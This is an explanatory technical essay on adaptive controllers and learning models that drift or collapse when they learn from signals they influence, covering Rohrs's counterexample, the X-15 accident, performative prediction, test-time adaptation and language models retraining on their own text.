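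An engineer can provide excitation by adding a test signal, such as a small force that nudges the device back and forth. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023) point out in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* that this deliberately makes control worse, and that guaranteeing enough excitation is typically impossible for general nonlinear systems. For instance, a car travelling straight at a constant speed provides little information about how its tyres will grip in a bend.

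Muntwiler and his co-authors use a simple example to show that standard methods for estimating a system's state and its settings together can diverge without excitation, even when the noise is small. Those methods hold each new estimate of the settings close to an earlier estimate, so small errors can accumulate. Their method instead holds every estimate of the settings close to the same fixed guess. They prove that the error in the estimated state then stays in proportion to the noise, plus an amount that depends on how wrong the guess was. The proof does not cover the error in the estimated settings.

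The same idea improves the leakage rule. A leak of 0.002(k − 3) pulls k toward 3 instead of zero. With noise of 0.1, k settles near 8, and without noise it settles at 3, so bursting does not occur. However, 3 has to be a good guess, because if the device changed so that it was stable only with k above 4, the leak would keep pulling k back into the unstable range.

Large neural networks make the problem harder because many combinations of weights produce the same output. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a falling prediction error therefore does not make the weights of a multilayer network converge. The paper's stability proof requires both persistent excitation and a damping term, which works like leakage.

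### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the controlled system's structure, including an upper limit on its complexity. Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected that no real system satisfies this, because every system has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out. In their best-known example, which Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe, the controller's model of the system was

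2 / (s + 1)

which means that the output moves toward twice the input with a time constant of one second. The real system also contained a component that the model omitted:

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

This hidden component reacts about fifteen times faster than the rest, and an engineer might reasonably ignore it. The controller's task was to make the output y follow a command r as smoothly as a reference model, 3 / (s + 3). It had two settings, a feedback gain f and a command gain c:

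u = f·y + c·r

Without the hidden component, the ideal values would be f = −1 and c = 1.5. The simulations started at f = −0.65 and c = 1.14, where the loop is stable even with the hidden component.

| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Output and settings grow, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
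| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but f drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time, but f drifts until the loop is unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the hidden component makes the loop respond half a cycle late, so its corrections reinforce the oscillation. An engineer can avoid giving commands at that frequency. The last two simulations are more worrying because disturbances, which an engineer cannot choose, caused drift at frequencies where the loop's delay was harmless.

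The drift arises because the update multiplies the error by a measured signal that contains the same disturbance. If the error contains a·sin(ωt) and the signal contains b·sin(ωt + φ), their product has the average value

½ab·cos φ

and the setting moves by an amount proportional to this every second, without limit. In the earlier example, y² was the simplest case, with both signals equal. If that example's sensor has no noise but always reads 1 unit too high, k still passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes.

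A constant command also provides too little excitation to determine two settings. The output matches the command whenever f + c = 0.5, so f = −10 with c = 10.5 fits as well as f = −1 with c = 1.5. The data do not prevent the settings from drifting along this line, although the loop becomes unstable once f is below about −17.

According to Rohrs and his co-authors, any disturbance, however small, makes the settings drift to instability if it lasts long enough. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. When they gave the hidden component less damping, the settings did not have to drift as far, so a disturbance of 0.1 caused instability about as soon as one of 0.5 had before. Filtering the output or the error did not solve the problem.

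*Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), the first published version, contained simulation errors that two other researchers found. The corrected simulations of 1983 still led to the conclusion that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The disturbance was large, at 0.5 or a quarter of the command, and the team chose a large command signal partly so that instability would appear within a reasonable simulation time. The simulations therefore do not show how soon a real machine would fail, though they show that the earlier stability proofs did not apply to real machines.

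### The replies and a later proof

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the replies of the 1980s and early 1990s into two groups. Some kept the update rule and required commands that provided persistent excitation, while others changed the rule with modifications such as those described above. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues judge in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that most of the replies were qualitative or valid only near a particular operating point.

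They then proved a stronger result for projection. In their version, the update slows down as the setting approaches the cap and stops when it gets there. A large error quickly drives the setting close to the cap, where the loop behaves almost like a fixed controller known to be stable, so the error cannot keep growing. The setting may later leave the cap and the error may rise again, but then the same argument applies. The error therefore stays within a fixed bound for any command of limited size.

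For Rohrs's system, the cap on the size of f must be below 17.03, and Hussain and her co-authors chose 16.7. They repeated Rohrs's first command, 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. Without the cap, the loop became unstable. With it, f drifted for about 23 minutes, came close to the cap and stayed there, and the output remained bounded. Under a constant command of 10, f left the region near the cap and returned to it in a cycle that never ended. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the error is bounded. The error can still oscillate or be too large for the job.

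The result resolves only part of Rohrs's objection. It covers a system with one adaptive setting, while Rohrs's controller had two, and it omits disturbances in the measured output, which caused the most worrying failures. Calculating the limit of 17.03 also requires knowledge of the hidden component. An engineer without it would have to choose a much lower cap and test it on the real machine, and that cap could make the controller too weak for some conditions.

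### Ending adaptation and checking updates

Researchers are still working out when a controller should stop adapting. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) tested a stopping rule in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, using a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker vibrated the beam 20 times a second, while an adaptive controller with 30 settings drove a second shaker to cancel the movement at the tip.

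Their rule applies the basic update to the squared error, which gives a running average. The controller freezes its settings while the square root of this average is below a threshold and resumes adapting when it rises above it. An ordinary dead zone works poorly for a vibration, because the error passes through zero twice in every cycle and would keep switching adaptation off and on. In the experiment, the average covered about ten samples, or 0.05 seconds, which is one cycle of the disturbance.

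In both the simulation and the experiment, the controller first suppressed the vibration with or without the rule. The rule then kept the settings fixed, and the improvement lasted. Without it, the controller kept adapting, its settings drifted, and the vibration became worse again. Paredes Salazar and Goel made the simulation prone to drift by using light damping and adding noise, but the drift also appeared on the real beam. They tested only one disturbance frequency and have not yet proved that the rule keeps the error bounded in general.

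The threshold needed still depends on the noise. In the example with one setting, a threshold of 0.15 on the averaged error would stop the drift when the noise is 0.1. If the noise rose to 0.2, the average would stay above the threshold, and the controller would keep adapting until the loop failed after about 6 minutes.

An engineer can let the controller keep learning but check each update before using it. It is not enough for each new controller to be stable by itself, because switching between two stable controllers can make the loop unstable. If the switches are badly timed, each controller can amplify the movement left over from the previous one.

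Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give a condition that rules this out for controllers built from neural networks. A new controller may take over only if

G × (M + 1) × distance ≤ budget

where G limits how strongly the controlled system can amplify what goes into it, M is the same kind of limit for the new controller, and distance is how far the system is from its target at the moment of the switch. With G = 2 and a budget of 1, a controller with M = 4 may take over when the distance is at most 0.1, and a gentler one with M = 1 when it is at most 0.25. If the condition does not hold, the old controller stays in place. In the version that Saccani and his co-authors tested, the budgets also had to shrink over time, so that their squares added up to a finite total.

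In a simulation, two robots passed through a narrow gap while an adaptive controller attempted an update every tenth of a second. Over 50 runs, its average penalty, which combined distance from the target, control effort and closeness to obstacles, was 35 percent lower than that of a neural controller fixed after training. The difference was 40 percent when the robots received sudden jolts.

The guarantee holds only if the system is already stable or a fixed controller has stabilized it. The unstable device in the earlier example would first need a fixed k of, say, 2, with the learning controller added on top. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the system, and Saccani and his co-authors leave the problem of model errors to future work. Their method therefore controls the danger of switching but does not yet deal with the hidden components in Rohrs's objection.

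### The X-15 accident

The fatal X-15 flight of 15 November 1967 is often cited as a case of adaptive control causing a crash, but investigators disagree about adaptation's role. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

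The trouble began with an experiment in a wing pod. According to NASA (2015), a high-voltage part in the experiment's commercial motor produced electrical arcs in the thin air at high altitude, which disturbed the aircraft's electronics. The experiment had flown on another X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble. On this flight, the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight and was pointing 15 degrees to the right near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive, but the control system began to oscillate at a steady size, called a limit cycle, and the aircraft could not pull out. It broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

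In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky traced the loss of the X–15 to its adaptive controller. They had no flight data from the crash, so they took the order of events from the radio transcript. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated aircraft turned off course, spun and dived, and its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. They concluded that the fault had changed the aircraft too much for the controller to compensate by adjusting its gains.

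A planned rocking of the wings was excessive in the real flight but normal in the simulation, and only the real aircraft recovered from its spin. More importantly, the 80 percent loss was an assumption, so the simulation shows that such a fault could have led to a similar crash, but not that it did. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a later journal article by the same researchers, says only that the interaction between aircraft and controller "might have led to the instability".

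Dydek and his co-authors also simulated a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight safely after the same fault. This comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the modern controller also had more measurements to work with, was built on a different fixed controller, and explicitly accounted for the limits of the control surfaces.

Later analysis linked to NASA attributed the limit cycle to the structural filters combined with the limited speed of the actuators, rather than to adaptation. Structural filters remove the airframe's vibrations from the sensor signals, but they also delay those signals slightly. An actuator that cannot move fast enough adds a further delay, which increases with the size of the swings. Together, the delays can sustain an oscillation even if the gain never changes. NASA's 1971 report on the controller had already mentioned problems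 with actuator speed limits and structural resonance during development.

The later work, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), had better evidence about the flight itself. It used reconstructed flight data as well as simulation, and examined the electrical power and cockpit instruments along with the controller. NASA's 2015 article still states that the control system "contributed" to the accident, but this is compatible with the later conclusion, because the control system included the filters and actuators. The most direct test would be to simulate the same flight with the gain frozen at its value when the oscillation began. If the oscillation continued, adaptation could not be sustaining it.

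A critical flight instrument also played a part. Engineers had modified it for an experiment, and NASA's article lists its failure to show which mode it was in as a primary contributing factor. Staff on the ground also saw faults that they didn't tell Adams about, because they assumed he knew more about his situation than they did.

NASA continued to develop adaptive control after the accident. For its Space Launch System rocket, engineers added an adaptive part to a controller with fixed gains. This part makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude, and less strongly when the signals contain unwanted oscillations. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories designed to resemble the rocket's flight. Jeb Orr, who took part in the X-15 analysis, warned against relying on simulation alone, saying that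 designers who did so might have missed the X-15's limit cycle. His team explained it with an older pencil-and-paper method that estimates how strongly and how late a component responds to oscillations of each size.

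## Models that learn from signals they influence

A model that influences its own feedback can settle on a wrong value even if its sensors are perfect. The loop gain determines how wrong that value is and how strongly noise disturbs it.

### Loop gain

Take again the trading program whose quotes other traders copy, but let the loop gain be any number b instead of one half:

signal = truth + b × setting + noise

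The truth here is the spread that would exist without the program. Putting this signal into the basic update, with adaptation rate η, gives

new setting = [1 − η(1 − b)] × old setting + η × truth + η × noise

Without noise, the setting stops moving once it equals the signal, at

settled value = truth / (1 − b)

Noise keeps the setting moving around that value. Each update multiplies its distance from the settled value by 1 − η(1 − b) and adds η times the new noise. In the long run this distance has the same variance, V, before and after an update. With noise variance r,

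V = [1 − η(1 − b)]²V + η²r

which gives

V = ηr / [(1 − b)(2 − η(1 − b))]

The table uses η = 0.1, r = 1 and a true spread of 10 cents.

| Loop gain b | Settled value (cents) | Noise variance V | Updates needed to close half of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.053 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.10 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.50 | 69 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 693 |

At b = 0.9, the setting ends up at ten times the true value, and its noise variance is nearly ten times as large as it would be without the setting's influence on the signal. Both effects occur because the signal moves with the setting, which hides most of the error. When the setting is 1 cent too high, the signal rises by 0.9 cents, so the program measures an error of only 0.1 cents. It then corrects 1 percent of the gap at each update instead of 10 percent, so noise from many more old readings stays in the setting.

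The problem does not show up in the program's own records. At b = 0.9, the program's prediction errors have a variance of 1.005, slightly less than the 1.053 for a program with no influence. The correlation between successive errors is −0.005, close to the zero that normally indicates a well-chosen rate. The setting forecasts the next spread well but is a bad estimate of what the spread would be if the program stopped quoting.

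If b is 1, the setting rises indefinitely, by an average of 1 cent per update. If b is 1.1, it rises from 10 cents to about 197 cents after 100 updates and about 705 cents after 200. A lower adaptation rate slows the rise but cannot prevent it.

Loop gain can also be negative. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the delay on a road, and each extra minute in the forecast drives away enough cars to cut the real delay by 3 minutes, so b = −3. If the delay would be 40 minutes without a forecast, the forecast settles at 10. Here the adaptation rate η does matter, because the forecast swings more and more widely whenever η(1 − b) exceeds 2, which in this example means a rate above 0.5. At a rate of 0.6, a forecast that starts at 11 minutes goes to 8.6, 12.0, 7.3, 13.8, 4.6 and 17.5. At a rate of 0.1, it moves smoothly back to 10.

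An engineer can measure the loop gain, b, by changing the setting on purpose. If the trading program holds its setting at 10 cents for 200 readings and at 12 cents for another 200, and the average signal rises by 1.8 cents, then the estimate of b is 0.9, with a typical error of 0.05. The program can then subtract b × setting from each signal before it updates. Even a rough estimate removes most of the bias. If the program uses 0.85 when b is 0.9, the remaining loop gain is 0.05, and the setting settles at 10.5 cents instead of 100. The method assumes that other traders respond quickly and in proportion to the change, which may not hold for large changes.

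### When repeated retraining settles

Many operators retrain their models from scratch instead of adjusting them a little at a time. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

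In their analysis, the operator deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits the best model to those data and deploys that one next. A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the settings. The smoothness, β, limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions), and so how strongly the settings are pushed to change. The curvature, γ, is how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. If the minimum is nearly flat, a small shift in the data can move the best settings a long way.

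The ratio εβ/γ acts as the loop gain, the largest fraction of a change in the settings that can return as a further change at the next retraining. In the spread example, with a squared-error loss, this ratio equals the absolute value of b, so full retraining settles if b lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the ratio is 0.5, seven rounds remove 99 percent of the distance, but if it is 0.9, it may take 44.

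Retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. The data jump at that threshold, so no finite ε can bound how fast they change, and the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. In another example, the loss is linear, so it has no curvature, and retraining flips the model between the two ends of its permitted range, however weak its influence on the data is.

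Noise makes the requirements stricter. When each round of retraining uses a limited sample, the proof assumes that ε is below half of γ/β. With enough data in each round, the model then reaches and stays in a small region around the stable point, but the data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record.

In their survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain a further difficulty for models that update after every reading. Noise in one reading changes the model, which in turn changes the distribution the next reading comes from. Such a model still converges if its adaptation rate shrinks over time, but the curvature γ in the usual formulas becomes γ − εβ. When εβ/γ is 0.9, guaranteeing a given accuracy takes roughly a hundred times as many updates as without influence. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, redeploying after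 every reading works well when the influence is weak, but collecting a larger batch before each deployment converges faster when it is strong.

A stable model need not be the best one. Perdomo and his co-authors illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin's natural bias is μ, and a forecast of θ adds εθ to it. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), the same form as truth/(1 − b), but the forecasting error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the best is 0.33. The larger forecast overstates the bias, but it also makes the coin easier to predict by making it more lopsided. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A low forecasting error can therefore mean that a model has made the world more predictable, whether or not anyone wanted that.

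These results apply only partly to large adaptive models. The original proof assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, but traders and drivers remember what happened. The proof also requires curvature that neural networks lack. Without it, an operator can expect only approximate stability, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may settle on a model far from the best, or even on the worst possible one.

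### Models that label their own data

In test-time adaptation, nearly all of the feedback comes from the model itself. The method updates a trained model on the data it receives in use, such as foggy images from a car's camera when the training images were clear. This data has no labels, so the update has to rely on the model's predictions.

*Tent* (2020) introduced a widely used version that minimizes entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

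H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible classes and p is the probability the model gives to each. A prediction of 60 percent cat and 40 percent dog has an entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. At 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33. The update changes the model's settings to lower this number, and it falls in the same way whether or not the animal is a cat.

With two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let z be the log-odds, the logarithm of one class's probability divided by the other's. If the update could change z directly, it would be

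new z = z + η × z × p(1 − p)

The added term always has the same sign as z, so whichever class is ahead moves further ahead. Near 50:50, each update multiplies the lead by about 1 + η/4. This is similar to a loop gain above 1, but the growth slows as the model approaches certainty.

Other methods use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct answers for training. One confident mistake can produce more. Suppose a model labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. The update strengthens the link between "wolf" and whatever the model detected in the picture, including the snow. The next snowy photograph, perhaps of a sheep, is more likely to get the label "wolf", and that prediction becomes another training example. Raising the probability of one class lowers the probability of others, so labels that the model uses less often become even less likely. Eventually, the model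 may assign every image to one of a few classes, which researchers call collapse. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar build-up of errors in models that answer questions about text or judge its sentiment.

Many methods try to prevent this by having a second copy of the model, the teacher, produce the pseudo-labels. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the weights of the model being trained, the student. Typically, each update sets the teacher's weights to 99.9 percent of their old values plus 0.1 percent of the student's. The teacher's original weights then make up 37 percent of the average after 1,000 updates and less than 1 percent after 5,000, so the teacher eventually picks up the student's errors too.

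In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) compared this slow teacher with one that never changed. They used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, and ran through the sequence either once or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent for one kind of training signal, which rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher.

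| Model | One pass | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never adapted | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Slow teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 |

A test of ordinary length would have shown almost no difference between the teachers. In another method, Sójka and colleagues made the teacher update ten times more slowly. This slower teacher beat the frozen one over 20 passes but did much worse over 100. The lower rate delayed the failure without preventing it, as happens with parameter drift in a controller.

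Accuracy does not collapse in every test. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods, including Tent, through 256 batches of small corrupted images without a reset. Accuracy did not drift downwards. Tent's accuracy on image noise was 74.4 percent at first and 76.4 percent when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. The run was short, so it does not rule out failure over a longer one.

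### Fewer and fewer labels

A shrinking range of predicted classes can reveal that a model is collapsing, even when no correct labels are available. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) measures this range by averaging the pseudo-labels over a recent window and converting the entropy of that average into an effective number of classes. This number is 1,000 for a model that spreads its predictions evenly over 1,000 classes, and falls to 10 if the model uses only ten of them equally. In the paper's experiments, errors tended to rise as this number fell.

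Amar and Lindenbaum also tested EATA, which is designed to avoid bad updates by learning only from confident predictions that differ from recent ones. Some classes in the data appeared up to 250 times as often as others, and the common classes kept changing. A run counted as a collapse if the model afterwards misclassified more than 95 percent of clean images. EATA did not collapse in any of three runs at a learning rate chosen for stability, but it collapsed in four of eight runs at a rate 60 times higher. The complete method might have done better, because Amar and Lindenbaum had switched off EATA's regularizer, which penalizes changes to important weights. Tent collapsed in all three runs at each of two higher rates, but those were 320 and 600 times its stable rate.

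Their remedy keeps a queue of recent predictions, rescales them so that every class receives about the same total probability, and trains the model partly on the rescaled predictions. With this addition, none of the eight fast EATA runs collapsed, and the average error fell from 77 to 57 percent.

Equal shares are wrong when the input contains only some of the classes. In a test with images from 50 of the 1,000 classes, EATA at a cautious rate had an error of 44.2 percent by the fifth pass without the remedy and 48.7 percent with it. A narrow range of predictions may mean that the model is collapsing or that the scene has become monotonous, and the predictions alone aren't enough to tell which.

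Another way to stop a collapse is to restore the original weights from time to time. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that resetting on a fixed schedule is too late for some models and unnecessary for others, and that each full reset discards everything the model has learned. Their method resets when predictions become more concentrated than their running average. It restores the layers nearest the output first, because errors from wrong labels tend to start there, and includes earlier layers when predictions are more concentrated. On a hard benchmark of continually changing corruptions, this improved accuracy by 44 percent relative to the best earlier method. The trigger still depends on the model's own predictions, so it has the same ambiguity.

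### A language model that trains on its own text

A language model that trains on text it has just written influences both its inputs and its labels, while an image classifier influences only its labels. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) uses such language models to separate the effect of learning from the effect of the model's influence on its data.

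Their models update some of their weights while running, to store information from text too long to process at once. Each model first read about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real book. It then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens, and in the closed-loop condition it updated its weights after each chunk. A matched model also wrote and read its own text but discarded the resulting updates. At intervals, Luo and his co-authors tested both models on later passages of the book, without letting the tests affect what followed.

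They measured how well the models predicted those passages by their loss, in nats. A model's loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. When the average loss rises by 1 nat, the typical probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

By the end, keeping the updates had added 3.01 nats to the loss of a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 nats for one with 760 million and 0.40 nats for one with 3 billion. This made the typical probability of the right token about 20, 400 and 1.5 times lower, respectively. The harm did not grow steadily with size, and the models differed in their training, so these results do not show how a larger model would behave. The two conditions had stayed close together for the first 16,000 tokens, which is about the length of earlier tests.

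The closed loop might have failed only because generated text is poor training material. Luo and colleagues tested this with fixed generation, in which a frozen copy of the original model generated all the text and a separate copy trained on it. The second copy made as many updates on generated text as in the closed loop, but its updates could not change the text it trained on next. The table gives the loss on the real book in nats.

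| Condition | 125 million parameters | 760 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.35 | 2.79 |
| End, updates discarded | 3.38 | 2.94 |
| End, fixed generation | 3.44 | 3.01 |
| End, closed loop | 6.39 | 8.94 |

Breaking the loop removed 98.3 percent of the harm in the smaller model and 98.8 percent in the larger one. In a related test, the weights moved further from their starting values under fixed generation than in the closed loop, but the damage was far smaller, so distance from the original weights would not have been a reliable sign of damage.

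Fixed generation also changes the text, since the closed loop ended in almost constant repetition. In a third comparison, recorded replay, Luo and his co-authors kept the text the same by saving the degraded text and giving it to a model that had not written it. Reading the text without learning from it raised that model's loss by 1.61 nats, because the text stayed in the model's context while it made predictions. Reading and learning raised the loss by 3.87 nats, and the additional 2.27 nats came from the updates. Resetting only the weights would therefore leave some of the harm until the degraded text left the context.

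They also compared keeping and discarding a single update. On average, an update improved prediction of the chunk it came from and worsened prediction of the next real passage. In the closed loop, keeping one update raised the loss on that next passage by an average of 0.006 nats early in the stream and 0.113 nats late in it. Most updates still did almost no harm. In a test of late passages, each eight chunks long, the median increase was 0.006 nats and the mean was 0.75, because a few texts accounted for nearly all of the increase.

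### Smaller updates, resets and independent checks

Shrinking each update to one-sixteenth of its normal size reduced the harm from 1.19 to 0.39 nats, but it also cut the benefit of learning from real text by more than half. Lowering the learning rate worked better for Qwen3-4B, a conventional model. It lost 1.23 nats in the closed loop at one learning rate, but at a tenth of that rate it showed no clear harm and kept most of the benefit. It is unknown whether the harm would appear over a longer run.

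Resets involved a sharper trade-off. Restoring the original weights every eight chunks left 5.8 percent of the harm but only 44.1 percent of the benefit on real text. Resetting every 32 chunks left 64 percent of the harm. The operator therefore has to know roughly how quickly the loop goes wrong before choosing an interval.

Real text reduced the harm more when it was evenly spaced than when it came in bunches. When Luo and his co-authors replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real ones, about 6 percent of the harm remained, and the model never trained on more than three of its own chunks in a row. When the same number of real chunks came in bunches, about 60 percent remained, because the model sometimes trained on twelve of its own in a row.

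Their main remedy, called Settlement, tests each update before making it permanent. It works in four steps:

1. The model calculates an update from the new text but applies it only to a temporary copy.
2. The current model and the copy both predict a passage of independent real text.
3. If the copy predicts the passage at least as well, the update becomes permanent. Otherwise, the model discards it.
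4. The next update starts from whichever version the test kept.

On streams of generated text, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates in the small model and 18 of 312 in the larger one. This was close to switching learning off, and the final losses were within 0.07 nats of those of models that discarded every update. On a stream of real text, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates and did slightly better than a model that kept them all.

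Updates that each pass a test separately can still make a model worse when combined, so the exact version that will go into use has to be tested. Luo and colleagues tested each update separately against the same starting model, then added all the approved ones together. The combined model was 1.09 nats worse than one that had learned nothing.

If the operator knows which text the model wrote, excluding that text from training takes fewer resources than settlement and works slightly better. Settlement did better when at least 39 percent of the labels showing which text the model wrote were wrong. It also helps when the model produces all the training data, as when an agent learns from its own actions.

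One such agent, built on Qwen3-4B, searched a simulated shop for products that matched a description. It bought exactly the right product in 16.0 percent of tasks without learning, 10.5 percent in the closed loop, 18.0 percent with fixed generation and 18.5 percent with Settlement. Its average score, which gave partial credit for near misses, was highest in the closed loop, so an operator who watched only that score would have chosen the version that bought the right product least often. The test tasks may have overlapped with those that Settlement used for its checks, so its small lead over fixed generation is weak evidence that it works better.

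In simulated household tasks, a larger agent completed 87 percent of unfamiliar tasks without learning. When it learned in the closed loop, it completed none of them in two of three runs at each of two update sizes. With Settlement, it averaged 90 to 91 percent. But Settlement required the old and new versions to attempt 20 validation tasks each for every 25 tasks of work, so the agent spent more attempts on checking than on the work itself.

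### What carries over from language models

The method of these experiments doesn't require a language model, so it applies to other systems more readily than the numbers do. An engineer can let a frozen model act while a copy learns from the results, and compare that copy with a model that both acts and learns. If the second does much worse, its influence on its own feedback is a likely cause. The engineer can also replay a recorded stream with learning on and off.

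The amount of influence differs greatly, though. In the closed loop, the language model wrote all of its later training text, while a small fund contributes only a little to the prices it learns from, and a car's sensors mostly record things the car did not cause. This outside information limits the damage, as the real chunks did, as long as it keeps arriving and the model can separate it from its own effects. In a market, the model often can't do this because a single price combines the effects of the fund's own purchases, everyone else's, and the reactions of other programs, which can be violent, as in the Flash Crash of 2010.

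Independent test data are also harder to find. A large trade affects the share prices that follow it, whereas a language model's output does not change later passages of a book. The trader would therefore need results from periods or shares in which the program did not trade, and those may differ in other ways. Developers could test an update to a car's model on recordings from other vehicles, but such an open-loop test would not show how drivers respond to the updated car. A frozen model that acts while its copy learns collects data only about its own way of acting, so the copy may do badly when it takes over.

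### Networks trained offline and then put in control

A frozen model still influences the signals it receives. When a frozen neural network controls a machine, its actions take the machine into situations that its training data may not have covered.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated joint like one in a wearable robot. A simple fixed controller first moved the joint gently back and forth while the computer recorded 150 measurements. Lippi trained a small network on them to correct the controller's remaining errors, then froze the network and commanded much larger movements. In 64 of 100 runs, the joint's motion diverged. In the other 36, the mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the fixed controller alone.

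When the network kept learning during the larger movements, with a limit on the size of each update, the error fell to 0.004. A low learning rate gave an average of 0.71, with wide variation between runs. A high rate without the limit gave 19.3, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.4 radians in a joint whose range ended at 5. All these averages cover only the 36 runs in which the frozen network did not diverge.

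The simulation isolates the network's influence less cleanly than fixed generation does, because the task changed at the same time. The joint's stiffness hardly mattered in small movements but dominated in large ones. A network trained only on small movements would probably have made large errors on large movements even if its output had affected nothing. Repeating the small movements with the frozen network in control would distinguish the effect of the network's influence from that of the change in task.

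Lippi identifies another problem that arises before deployment. An unstable machine needs a working controller while engineers collect the training data, and that controller reacts to every disturbance, so its commands are correlated with the noise. Averaging depends on the two being uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the network can learn the controller's reactions as if they were properties of the machine. Lippi also tested a correction for this, but the corrected network still distorted the size of the movements by 48 percent once frozen.

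Lippi's condition for safe learning has the same form as the limit on η(1 − b). The adaptation rate multiplied by the steepest curvature of the loss must stay below 2, and the fixed controller must keep the joint stable at every setting the network might reach. Lippi notes that calculating that curvature while the machine is running is impractical, so he used the limit on update size instead. A conventional adaptive controller with a simpler model of the joint had a stability proof and achieved an error of 0.006, nearly as low as the learning network's.

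## Trading models that learn from their own results

A trading model can learn from its own profits and losses. These measure what the trader cares about, but they are so noisy that a good model and a worthless one can look alike for years.

### How long a track record has to be

The Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's average profit with the size of its swings:

Sharpe ratio = average yearly return above the interest rate / standard deviation of yearly returns

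If a strategy beats the interest rate by 5 percent a year on average, with a standard deviation (typical swing) of 10 percent, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

Over T years, luck typically moves the average return by the standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing the average by this amount gives the t-statistic:

t = average / (standard deviation / √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

A common standard of evidence is a t-statistic of 2, which a worthless strategy reaches by luck about once in 44 trials. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 takes four years on average to reach that standard, and one with a ratio of 0.5 takes sixteen. After four years, the first strategy still has only an even chance of showing a t-statistic of 2 or more.

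Measuring returns daily doesn't shorten the wait. With 252 trading days in a year, the average daily return is 252 times smaller than the yearly one, the standard deviation is √252 times smaller, and there are 252 times as many readings, so the t-statistic is the same. *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization* (Chen, Yu and Zhao, 2026) shows that even with continuous price data, the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratio falls only in proportion to 1/time.

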